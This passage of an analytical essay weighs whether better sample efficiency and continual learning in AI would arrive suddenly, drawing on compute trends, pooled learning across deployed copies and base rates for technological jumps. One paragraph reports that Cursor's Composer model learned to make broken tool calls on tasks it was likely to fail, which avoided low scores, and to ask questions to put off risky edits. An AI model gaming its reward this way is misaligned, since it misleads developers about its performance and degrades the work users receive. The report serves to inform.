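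In RL, developers were short of both compute and data. Epoch AI estimates that they had been increasing RL compute about tenfold every four months, and says the growth was probably limited by how quickly they could build practice tasks. It expected that pace to last little more than a year, because RL would by then take up much of the training budget.

A breakthrough would therefore arrive while developers are short of data in some areas and short of computation in most. A method that needs little computation per token would help in every area, while one with a high k and an even higher c would help mainly in areas with little data.

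### The computing cost of known methods

The main reason to doubt a large latent gain is that nearly every known way of saving data uses extra computation. The ordinary eight-model ensemble in Slowrun had a k of about 10, but its 256 passes gave it a c of 256, so its compute multiplier was only 0.04. World models reduce the need for real practice by running a great deal of simulated practice. If future methods follow this pattern, existing computers will yield little extra general capability, and the benefits will arrive gradually as computation grows.

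The mathematics experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to needing no extra computation. An ensemble of eight models trained on only 4 billion tokens matched a run on 73 billion. Each pass by all eight models processes 32 billion tokens, so three passes would take more computation than the larger run. With four passes, k/c would be about 0.57. A small improvement in either k or c could make such a method worthwhile even for a developer with plenty of data.

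Some gains require almost no extra computation. Stronger weight decay, for example, adds none per pass. In the Slowrun track with a fixed time limit, entrants raised the data multiplier from 3.9 to 6.1 in two months, a factor of about 1.6, without using more machine time. That gain is useful, but if computation grows fivefold a year, it equals only about three and a half months of scaling.

Heavy computation per token also matters less when the amount of data is small, as it is for most individual jobs. Suppose a developer has 10 million tokens of expert work in one profession and a method that needs 10,000 times the usual computation per token. Learning the profession would take as much computation as ordinary training on 100 billion tokens, which is 0.25% of a pretraining run on 40 trillion tokens for a model of the same size. A company could easily do this for a few valuable professions,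 though 400 of them would take as much computation as the whole pretraining run.

So the objection is strongest against the claim that everything would suddenly improve at once. It is weaker against Patel's forecast about jobs, because a developer could accept a very expensive method if it learned from the few examples available.

### Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like learner

Byrnes expects the opposite of this pattern. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that about one consumer gaming chip will be enough to run an AI as capable and as fast as a person, and even to train it from scratch. He thinks training will take 1,000 times less computation than training a language model took in 2022. A method like that would save both data and computation.

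He bases the guess on the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he thinks is a fairly uniform learning algorithm, made of about 100 million similar units and simple enough for a small genome to specify. He argues that because nobody knows how it works, there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that researchers haven't found. He doesn't expect it to follow the scaling laws of present models, and notes that even older recurrent language models and transformers follow different curves.

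If Byrnes is right, existing compute could yield a very large gain. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train. Colossus 2 could perform a thousandth of that, 6 × 10²⁰, in about one second at 40% of full speed. Grok 4 used over 800,000 times as much as that thousandth, or 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would take about eight and a half years to increase by that ratio. But Byrnes doesn't believe that any amount of computation would bring language models to this level.

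In the essay, Byrnes doesn't defend the figure, which he says rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. People learn from little data, but this doesn't show that the figure is right, since a brain might do a great deal of computation on each word. A person is awake for about 105,000 hours before age 18. To total 6 × 10²⁰ operations over that time, the brain would have to do the equivalent of about 1.6 × 10¹² useful operations a second. With roughly 100 trillion synapses, that is one operation per synapse every minute or so. Most of what synapses do would then have to be irrelevant to learning, or simple enough to imitate with far less computation.

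At 10¹⁵ operations a second, or ten per synapse, the total is about 4 × 10²³ operations. No gaming chip could do that many in a reasonable time. But the total is less than a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4, although it leaves out whatever evolution contributed. If the brain's true rate is close to 10¹⁵ operations a second, a method that saves both data and computation is possible, even if it needs much larger machines than Byrnes expects.

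## What learning from deployed copies would add

Patel's forecast also depends on experience that developers don't have yet. Copies of a model would gather it at work and share it. Human workers can't pool their experience this way. An experienced claims handler can teach a new colleague, but only slowly and incompletely.

### How pooled learning would work

1. A developer puts copies of one model into different jobs. Some handle insurance claims, some keep accounts and some write software.
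2. Each copy learns from its own work, including corrections from colleagues and the results of its decisions.
3. The developer combines what the copies have learned into one model.
4. The new model replaces the old copies. A copy that has only kept accounts can now handle claims too, and the cycle begins again.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel credits Beren Millidge with one version of the third step, in which the copies would become specialists and a central "hive mind" model would learn from all of them by distillation in batches.

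A thousand copies working around the clock would put in 24,000 hours a day, about as much as one person does in 12 years of full-time work. A million copies would do about 12,000 years of full-time work every day.

Pooling can also make up for poor sample efficiency. Suppose a certain problem comes up once in a 40-year career, or once in about 80,000 hours of work. If copies work at a person's pace, they would take this long to meet it often enough to learn from it:

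| Examples needed | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 11 months | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | 91 years | 33 days |

A data multiplier of 100 therefore helps as much here as having 100 times as many copies.

Once the cycle is running, it doesn't need any new algorithm. A better model can do more kinds of work, and the added experience makes it better still. Dwarkesh Patel calls the possible result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in a passage that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*.

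### Diminishing returns to copies

Whether progress would accelerate depends on how much each additional copy adds. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He suspects the gains will follow a power law in the number of copies.

A simple model shows what that would mean. Suppose a model's ability at a job, A, depends on the pooled hours of experience, E:

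A ∝ E^γ

Nobody has measured γ, which sets how quickly returns diminish. If it were 0.3, ten times the experience would double A. With a fixed number of copies, experience builds up in proportion to time, so A would double between week 1 and week 10, but would not double again until week 100.

For progress to accelerate, developers would have to deploy many more copies as models improved. If the number of copies grows as A^m, experience grows at a rate proportional to E^(γm). Growth is exponential when γm is 1 and faster than exponential when γm is more than 1. With γ at 0.3, m would have to exceed 3.3, so the number of deployed copies would have to grow more than tenfold each time ability doubled. Demand might rise that fast when AI first became able to do whole jobs, but developers would soon run out of chips.

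Patel's example covers a single occupation, though. A million copies spread over 1,000 occupations would put a thousand in each, the range where he expects each copy to learn the most. Returns also diminish more slowly in work where rare cases matter a lot, such as driving.

But many lessons are useful in only one workplace. Knowing how one laboratory prepares its slides doesn't help a copy in another laboratory. That copy has to learn its own laboratory's method from a few examples, so pooling what copies learn can't replace sample efficiency there.

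Better sample efficiency would also make the returns from adding copies diminish sooner. If one example is enough to learn from, a thousand copies would meet a once-in-a-career problem within days, and running a million copies instead would save only those few days. The number of copies would therefore matter less after a breakthrough than it does with today's methods.

More copies don't make results arrive sooner either. A million copies could finish a million month-long projects in a month, but the developer would need another month to see whether the improved model did better, which allows only 12 rounds of improvement a year.

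### Combining what the copies learn

The coding-assistant company Cursor already pools experience from its users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor updates its Composer model. In each round, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into scores, adjusts the model's parameters and tests the new version before release. A round takes about five hours, which would allow up to 1,750 rounds a year.

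The reported gains for Composer are small. In a comparison on live users, the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Tab, an earlier Cursor model that suggests code as a programmer types, improved more. Cursor says users accepted Tab's suggestions 28% more often after this kind of training, partly because it made 21% fewer of them.

Composer also learned some bad lessons. At first, Cursor threw out sessions in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which saved it from a low score. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor found and fixed both problems, but in a pooled system bad lessons reach every user along with the good ones.

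Cursor can update so often because programmers usually respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues say that training works best on sessions from the current version of the model. If a project took a month and the model changed every five hours, the result would come from a version 144 updates behind the current one. The developer would have to update less often or find a better way to learn from old attempts.

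All of Composer's users share one model, so Cursor can train it on the combined records of their sessions. Merging models that have each learned separately is harder. Suppose one copy in a thousand learns to handle a rare tax form. If the developer averages the parameters of all the copies, only a thousandth of that copy's change remains, unless others changed in the same way. Adding up the changes preserves the full change, but then thousands of changes interfere with one another, because most parameters contribute to many skills.

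Developers already use distillation, which avoids adding parameters together, to merge a few specialist models, but nobody has shown that it works for thousands of models that keep changing. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel concedes that merging many separately updated models may be harder than updating one customer's model. He expects researchers to solve the problem eventually, but he doesn't say how.

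Copies can share written notes much more easily, but notes take up room in the prompt. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* supposes that a model can hold a million tokens, uses half of them for its current task and writes 1,000 tokens of notes per task. At ten tasks a day, the notes would fill the other half in 50 days, by which time a new model may be available to compress them. But if 1,000 copies shared their notes, the space would be full in 72 minutes. A searchable archive could hold more, but the model would have to know what to look for.

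Some skills can't be passed on through notes. Patel imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once and leaves notes for the next. No matter how long the line is, no student will play well on the first attempt, because playing well takes practice that changes the player.

### The cost of separate models

A customer may want a model that learns only from its own work, but such a model can be expensive to run. To produce each token, a chip has to read parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many users of the same model at once. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, makes full use of the hardware only when generating more than 2,400 texts at once. One person with a private version might need over 100 times as much computation for the same work.

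A large company running thousands of agents at once could use a private model's full capacity, but a dentist's office could not. A task that costs 5 cents in computation on a shared model might cost the dentist $5 on a private one.

The estimate applies when the customer's lessons change the whole model. Developers can also train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and leave the shared model unchanged. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says an adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, but the method can't handle large changes in skill. Small firms could therefore have a cheap model adapted to their habits, while learning a new profession might require changing the whole model. That gives developers a strong reason to put professional skills into one shared model, which requires customers to share their data.

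### Work that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AI could not become superhuman at everything by improving itself inside a data centre, because for most tasks there is no data to learn from yet. A learning method can multiply the value of existing data, but it can't make up for having none.

Reed starts by observing that models get good at what they practise. They can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Mechanize describes an engineer spending a week on each practice task to correct one failure in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that skills still transfer poorly between tasks.

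He then guesses that if the internet had never existed, developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make AI as good at programming as it is now. Programming was easy for AI to learn because programmers left their actual work online, and that work is text. For most other tasks, the web has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well.

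Paying people to write more advice wouldn't help, and Reed doubts that simulation would either. How well a product or plan works depends partly on how customers and rivals respond, which nobody knows in advance. For example, Reed spends weeks planning his strategy for the board game Twilight Imperium, and the other players ruin it within minutes. He also doubts that researchers could judge a new learning algorithm without real tasks to test it on.

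Reed concludes that the missing data can only come from deploying AI. So he agrees with Patel that deployment would make AI much better, but disagrees with people who expect a new method to get most of its gains from data developers already have.

### Recording the work and paying for it

Forethought answers such objections by pointing out that people can record the missing work. The roughly 330 years of experience from its 1,000 recorded workers equal about eight full careers, so a problem that comes up once in a career would appear about eight times. Eight examples would be enough for a learner as efficient as a person, but far too few for a model that needs thousands.

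Recording would be cheap compared with what AI companies already spend. Suppose the economy has 1,000 occupations and a developer pays 1,000 people in each of them an extra $1,000 a month. Four months of recording would cost $4 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Firms' reluctance to let models train on their data may be a bigger obstacle than money. Many firms rely on their data to set them apart from competitors, and a model trained on it could serve those competitors too. Forethought says the most successful sales pitch to firms today is a promise never to train on their data.

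Forethought suggests two ways a developer could persuade a firm to let it train on the firm's data. The developer could pay more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares, because a capable AI could earn far more from the data than the firm can. Or it could train a model that only the firm may use. Forethought finds the second option more convincing, and some services already offer something like it. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026), Amazon's cloud business lets companies build private variants of its models.

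Firms might still hold out for a better price. In Forethought's example, three companies control the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their data, AI raises the industry's profits to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third controls the missing ingredient and takes $4. The two sellers then share $1 instead of the $2 they earned before, so no pair wants to sell alone. If all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and could get $4 by holding out. Forethought isn't sure how realistic the example is.

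Developers can also put pressure on customers. Patel expects them to subsidise those who let models learn from their work, and perhaps to withhold their best models from the rest. Firms that agree could find it hard to leave, because switching to another developer would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience. Forethought expects competition to overcome customers' resistance, because once one firm in an industry uses AI that has learned the work, its rivals will soon have to do the same.

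The case for pooling is weaker, however, if each model is exclusive to one firm. If a bank's model is allowed to work only for that bank, copies at other firms can't learn from its work. Forethought accepts that exclusivity would slow learning. It would also require running a separate model for each firm, which is most expensive for small firms.

Forethought has the better argument about work that many people do on computers and whose results appear within days, such as bookkeeping, customer support and insurance claims. The steps are visible on the screen, and an efficient learner could start from a few months of recordings. Many firms do similar work and much of the knowledge is common to the whole occupation, so a developer doesn't need every firm to agree.

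Reed has the better argument for work whose success depends on how other people respond, especially when the response takes months. If company founders raise money once every two years, recording 1,000 of them for four months would capture only about 170 rounds of fundraising, and many of the consequences would come long after the recordings ended. Negotiators might also treat an AI differently from a person, so even good records of human negotiations could mislead it. Recordings also can't cover how a drone design performs in battle if nobody has flown it there yet.

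People start jobs they have never seen anyone do, and they learn from their first attempts. An AI that learned as efficiently could do the same, but it would also have to wait for the results.

### Continual learning at the end of 2026

All of this assumes that models can keep learning after release. In August 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The publication Transformer reports both statements and quotes Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, who thought the field was three to five big papers away from solving it.

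In early 2026, the legal and security publication Lawfare reported that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use. In August, Patel still wrote of continual learning as something in the future. In late November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) still described large language models as normally trained and then frozen.

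Most of what companies have shipped helps a model find or remember information without changing its parameters. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can search earlier messages and test results, a feature it introduced as an experimental setting in its coding tool Codex. This could help when a model's own summary leaves out something important, as in Patel's coding example. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers now mostly treat continual learning as a problem of managing what goes into the prompt.

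Some people think this will be enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that improved notes and longer prompts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in *Transformer*, thinks developers can get something indistinguishable from human learning by continuing to enlarge their systems.

Researchers have also published methods that do change the parameters:

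- Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, updates some parts of a network quickly and others slowly, so that new information doesn't overwrite old skills. The largest model in the experiments had 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that it probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".
- A method from NVIDIA lets a model adjust its parameters while it reads a long text, by learning to predict the text's next token. S&P Global (2026) thinks that this may be a more practical route to continual learning than relying on the prompt alone.
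- In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a model with 27 billion parameters examine its own graded answers to mathematics problems and edit its parameters. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points.

Downes thinks people may come to see the last result as a turning point. It is impressive because the model worked out the change itself. But according to Faisal, the edit weakened a tendency to run out of tokens before finishing an answer. Correcting one flaw is much easier than learning a job, and one successful edit doesn't show that a model could make hundreds of them without damaging other skills.

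Tests of learning from experience have had mixed results. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), leading models played the obscure board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times and could take notes between games. They did not improve and scored far below expert players. By October, GPT-6 Astra got perfect scores in over half of its attempts, but it relied on one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

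Astra does much better at learning within a single session. ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a system needs to work out and complete unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. That is an advance in sample efficiency, at least for puzzles of this kind, but the learning happens in the prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged.

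With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong. Cursor's models learn from their users and retain what they learn, but each round takes billions of tokens, and the models only write code. A laboratory could have something better that it hasn't released, although it would have strong commercial reasons to release it. Amodei's statement is harder to judge because he gave no date. The progress within sessions fits his statement, but the lack of lasting learning in released general-purpose models does not. Patel came closest, since he expected only partial versions in 2026.

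### How quickly the gains would arrive

Deployment would probably spread the gains over months and years. AI programming could improve within days of a breakthrough, because records of the work exist, users respond quickly and companies can already update a shared model. Gains in common office jobs would take months, mainly because of the time needed to reach agreements with firms and record the work. Gains in jobs whose results are slow to appear would take years, however many copies a developer ran.

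Competition should spread the gains over a longer period. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it only in June. If models learned mainly at work, a company that delayed this long would lose four months of experience, so it would have reason to release a weaker model earlier. Customers would then see a series of partial versions before a complete one.

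Some arguments support a sharper change. An AI that really learned like a person could become useful at a firm faster than any new employee, since it could read all the company's messages and files in minutes. Patel thinks employers would also take less risk, because they would be adding another copy of a worker they had already tested. In December 2025 he expected rivals to copy each advance quickly, but by August 2026 he expected experience from deployment to widen the leading company's advantage, which could concentrate the gains in its models.

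Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within about a year. That would require firms to agree to share their data almost immediately. If they refused, Reed thinks developers might go into business themselves and take over one industry at a time, which would take even longer.

AI capability might still jump at an individual workplace. A model that had learned the common parts of a job elsewhere could be nearly competent when it was deployed there and learn the local details in a week. These jumps would happen at different times in different workplaces, so capability across the whole economy would rise more smoothly than at any one of them.

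## Whether the advance would come in one step or many

A better learning method would make AI improve suddenly only if most of the benefit arrived at once. The closest precedents are past improvements in how developers train language models. Researchers have mostly measured how much computation those improvements saved rather than how much data, so these measurements are only indirect evidence about sample efficiency.

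### How fast training methods have improved

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI. Its researchers collected the prediction errors of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data and its date. They counted lower errors in newer models of the same scale as algorithmic progress. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

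Epoch AI's trend looks like a steady flow of inventions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify these inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, reversed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. For most improvements, it needed less than twice as much. An LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017, needed only 7.9 times as much computation as a model with all the improvements, whereas Epoch AI's trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period.

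Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as training budgets grow. One is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can use every earlier token directly. The other is the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and text. A rule from 2020 had led developers to build models too large for their training data, which did little harm at first but did more as budgets grew.

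One invention can produce years of apparent progress. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to C^−a for an LSTM and C^−b for a Transformer, where C is the training computation and b is larger than a. To match an LSTM trained with C, a Transformer needs computation proportional to C^(a/b). Its compute multiplier, which is C divided by the computation it needs, is therefore proportional to C^(1 − a/b), which rises with the budget even if nobody changes the algorithm.

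In the experiments, the Transformer's multiplier was 7.9 at a high error and 29 at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was 77 at budgets typical of 2017. For a 2023 budget, they estimate multipliers of 352 for the switch to early Transformers, 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for everything else they counted. The product is about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Better text and inventions they didn't test could explain the rest of Epoch AI's figure.

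The argument relies on a long extrapolation. Anson Ho, who led the original estimate, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of a 2023 compute budget. He still thinks the argument explains much of the trend. Gundlach and colleagues add that years of tuning might have made large LSTMs better than their experiments suggest.

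If *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right, algorithms have improved less regularly than the 8-month figure implies, with a few large changes and many small ones. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader took this as a sign that a third large change could have dramatic effects. Another replied that two cases are a small sample, and that neither change was very large when it was introduced.

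The numbers mostly support the second reader. When the Transformer appeared, training budgets were growing about fourfold a year. If algorithms were also improving 2.8-fold a year, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, a multiplier of 77 equals a little under two years of progress from both sources combined. The rest of the Transformer's advantage came later, as developers spent more on computation.

But a similar invention might have a more sudden effect now, because developers already have enormous budgets. If its advantage grew with scale, they could get the large multiplier in their first full training run instead of waiting years for budgets to grow. Gundlach and colleagues also note that such a method could look unimpressive in small experiments, or even do worse than existing methods, so researchers might overlook it until somebody tried it at scale.

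### Better algorithms or better text

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes argues that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He gets this figure by multiplying rough estimates of the improvement from each invention. The largest is about threefold, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. He says he has no experience training language models.

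A reader of the essay's first version objected that Gundlach and colleagues, on whom Byrnes relies, tested only six of more than 40 innovations. The reader estimated that Muon, a newer method for adjusting parameters, is worth a factor of 2 by itself. A co-author replied that the study covers only the period up to 2023. In response to such comments, Byrnes revised the essay and raised his own estimate from 3–5 to 10.

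Byrnes also disputes Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement every year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and because they are hard to connect, the share of their computing power it can use falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, they might count this as a compute multiplier of 1.5. Byrnes would count it as part of the growth in hardware, because otherwise the total would include the same gain twice. He admits that Amodei knows far more about training than he does.

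Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most algorithmic progress to better training text. He observes that Qwen 3 performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen 3 was also trained on large amounts of artificial text aimed at mathematics, programming and other skills that developers test. Millidge offers no measurements, but he proposes testing this by training old and new model designs on both old and new text.

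Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public training recipe and a public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten sets of questions. Newer text improved results as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and newer recipes as much as multiplying it by 3.7. Using the newest text and recipe together was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 15, well below the 44 that the product of the two figures would give.

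Their models used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre material. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Without them, many attempts to scale up would have become unstable or run out of memory.

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things:

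| What the estimate measures | Period | Yearly compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors of 231 models | 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Experiments with small models, extrapolated to larger budgets | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Core learning algorithm, without the Transformer and Chinchilla | 2018–2026 | about 1.3 |
| Test scores of small models, newer recipes only | 2019–2025 | 1.24 |
| Test scores of small models, newer text only | 2019–2025 | 1.51 |
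| Test scores of small models, both together | 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| Least computation that any model has used to reach a given capability | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

The last row comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It measures how quickly others can match an existing capability with less computation. Matching a capability is often easier than reaching it first, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, and the usual accounting leaves out the computation used to train the larger model. Ho's own best guess, which includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

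None of the figures in the table is a data multiplier. Better text lets a model reach a given score with less computation and fewer tokens, but doesn't make it better at learning from any particular example. So if Millidge is right, much of what people call algorithmic progress shows little improvement in sample efficiency. This fits Patel's doubt that training has become much more sample efficient in recent years. Ho and his co-authors did try to separate savings in data from savings in model size. They found that most of the progress came from savings in data, but small adjustments to the method changed the result.

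A jump also looks larger when measured against a slow trend in learning algorithms. At 1.24-fold a year, a new recipe with a compute multiplier of 10 would equal about 11 years of progress in recipes. On the faster trend that also includes computation and Amodei's guess, it would equal about nine months. An invention that was historic for machine learning research could therefore advance AI capability by only about as much as a good year does.

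### Sample efficiency in games and simulated robots

In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) used learning curves from published papers to measure how much training data each system needed to reach a fixed score. Sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari games, depending on the target score. On tasks with simulated robots, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the system received exact positions and every 4 to 9 months when it had to learn from images.

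Progress in sample efficiency on Atari games was uneven. It hardly improved in 2016, then improved quickly in 2017 after researchers began training systems to predict the whole range of possible scores instead of only the average. The record on the full set of 57 games dated from 2018, and Dorner found no improvement in 2020.

One of the largest gains needed no new idea. Researchers retuned Rainbow, a 2017 system, to update its network more often for each frame of play. On a smaller set of games, its sample efficiency rose more than tenfold, although one version used 32 times as much computation per frame. The earlier researchers wanted the highest score and could easily generate more practice, so they had little reason to use less of it. A neglected measure can improve suddenly when people start to care about it.

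The trend seems to have continued since. DQN, the 2015 system that Dorner used as one baseline, trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 trained on about 400,000 frames per game and beat the human player's score on the median game, which DQN had not done. This 500-fold reduction in frames is about nine doublings of sample efficiency in nine years. The comparison is rough because the newer test covers only 26 games, but it shows that a very large gain can build up through many separate advances.

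The trend can't continue forever. Dorner calculated that if it continued, one simulated robot would learn to walk from a single frame of experience within six and a half years.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives a broader base rate. It examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the energy of explosives. A jump counted as large if it equaled at least 100 years of earlier progress, and as robust if it clearly departed from any reasonable continuation of the trend. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump.

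The 32% is too high to use as a base rate for technology in general, because researchers chose the trends from about 90 suggestions of changes that might have been sudden (AI Impacts, 2019). A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, another attempt to estimate the base rate, makes the same point about selection. The figure also covers the whole recorded history of each trend, often centuries.

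A rate per year is more useful for a forecast. The trends averaged about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or a 1% chance per decade. Including robust jumps of 10 to 100 years of progress raises this only to about 1.4%. The true rate for an ordinary trend is probably lower because of how the trends were selected, although long periods of ancient history when little changed pull the average down.

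Both AI trends in the survey were fairly smooth. AlexNet, the 2012 network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. Chess programs made no jump worth more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* reports an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress for individual features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for other measures. Sample efficiency resembles such a feature, and most developers were not trying to maximise it, so it may be more likely to jump than the overall usefulness of AI.

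Progress also tended to speed up after a jump. In 1986, physicists discovered a new family of superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. The first one worked at a temperature not far above the earlier record. A related material the following year raised the record by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the yearly increase in the record rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees. If a new family of learning methods followed this pattern, its first example might look modest, and the large gain would come from the second or third.

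The survey is much better evidence against a ten-year jump in AI than against a smaller one. AI capability already improves so fast that a thousandfold compute multiplier equals only a little over two years of progress. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as even a moderate discontinuity, but employers and governments might find two years of progress in a month very abrupt.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

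Byrnes expects a jump far larger than any of these. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* has five main premises.

1. **Language models will not reach superintelligence.** Developers can make up for what the models lack with more computation and engineering, but only up to a point. A different kind of AI will go further.
2. **A fairly simple learning algorithm can do much more.** The human brain is his proof. The same basic design that people had on the African savannah later enabled them to farm, do science and build rockets, with no redesign for each activity.
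3. **Researchers can miss a simple idea for a long time.** Byrnes admits that very profitable breakthroughs are rarely available for years before anyone finds them, but he lists exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.
4. **The new algorithm will need very little computation.** If one consumer gaming chip is enough, as he guesses, researchers can test changes quickly and don't have to wait for new data centres.
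5. **Little work will separate a weak version from a very strong one.** Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years between the first results that seem impressive and superintelligence. By comparison, he says the forecast *AI 2027* allows for millions of person-years.

The fifth premise is Byrnes's belief that engineers won't need to adapt the new AI to each job. People can learn to control an unfamiliar robot without having their brains redesigned, and he thinks an AI with the right algorithm would learn in the same way. If he is right, one successful design would bring competence in many fields at once, so the advance would be sudden as well as powerful. He expects this even if AI systems don't improve their own design.

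He also argues from the history of language models. If researchers found the Transformer early and then improved the core algorithm less than tenfold in eight years, they must have been close to the limit of that approach almost from the beginning. Researchers who found a better approach might get close to its limit just as quickly. The new AI he expects would also depend much less on training data, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for the improvements in text that helped language models.

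This evidence is weaker than it looks. Early Transformers were near the limit in the sense that later ones needed only a few times less computation to reach the same error. But they could do far less than modern models, and developers needed years of larger training runs, better text and new training stages to close that gap. Byrnes's fourth premise removes the need for larger runs, so his case for suddenness depends heavily on his guess about the brain.

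The second premise has the best support, because people learn many unrelated skills with one kind of brain. But AI Impacts points out that societies have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. A simple algorithm could also work badly until researchers find the right settings and training experience. Byrnes doesn't argue for the first premise in the essay and says events should show fairly soon whether it is true.

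### Greenblatt's reply

In a reply to Byrnes, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that an AI that works out how to do a job would differ from one that needs special training for it. But he doubted that this would much affect how fast AI advances.

His reason is that even a very good learner benefits from deliberate training. A person who wants to master a difficult skill could build practice materials and test different ways of learning it, but only that person would benefit. An AI company can train one model and copy the result a million times. Greenblatt therefore expects even very capable AI systems to keep preparing training data for themselves wherever better performance is valuable. He agrees that they probably wouldn't need to for easier work, such as running a simulated restaurant.

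If so, the change from trained skills to self-taught ones would be gradual. Language models that automated much of the work of building training tasks and examples could learn many jobs before Byrnes's algorithm arrived. The algorithm would then be a smaller improvement than if it replaced the models of 2025.

Byrnes answered that sample efficiency can be misleading, because people often do things that nobody has done before and for which there are no samples. Greenblatt replied that one can still compare how much a person and an AI learn from the same experience. Byrnes's point matters most for work such as founding a company, where general reasoning may count for more than practice. Greenblatt's comparison is the useful one for learning how a particular laboratory prepares slides.

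### Do worse versions come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more general argument against sudden jumps. If a technology is valuable, many people try to build it, and somebody usually builds a worse version before anyone builds a good one. That version already has effects and attracts investment. Christiano therefore expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

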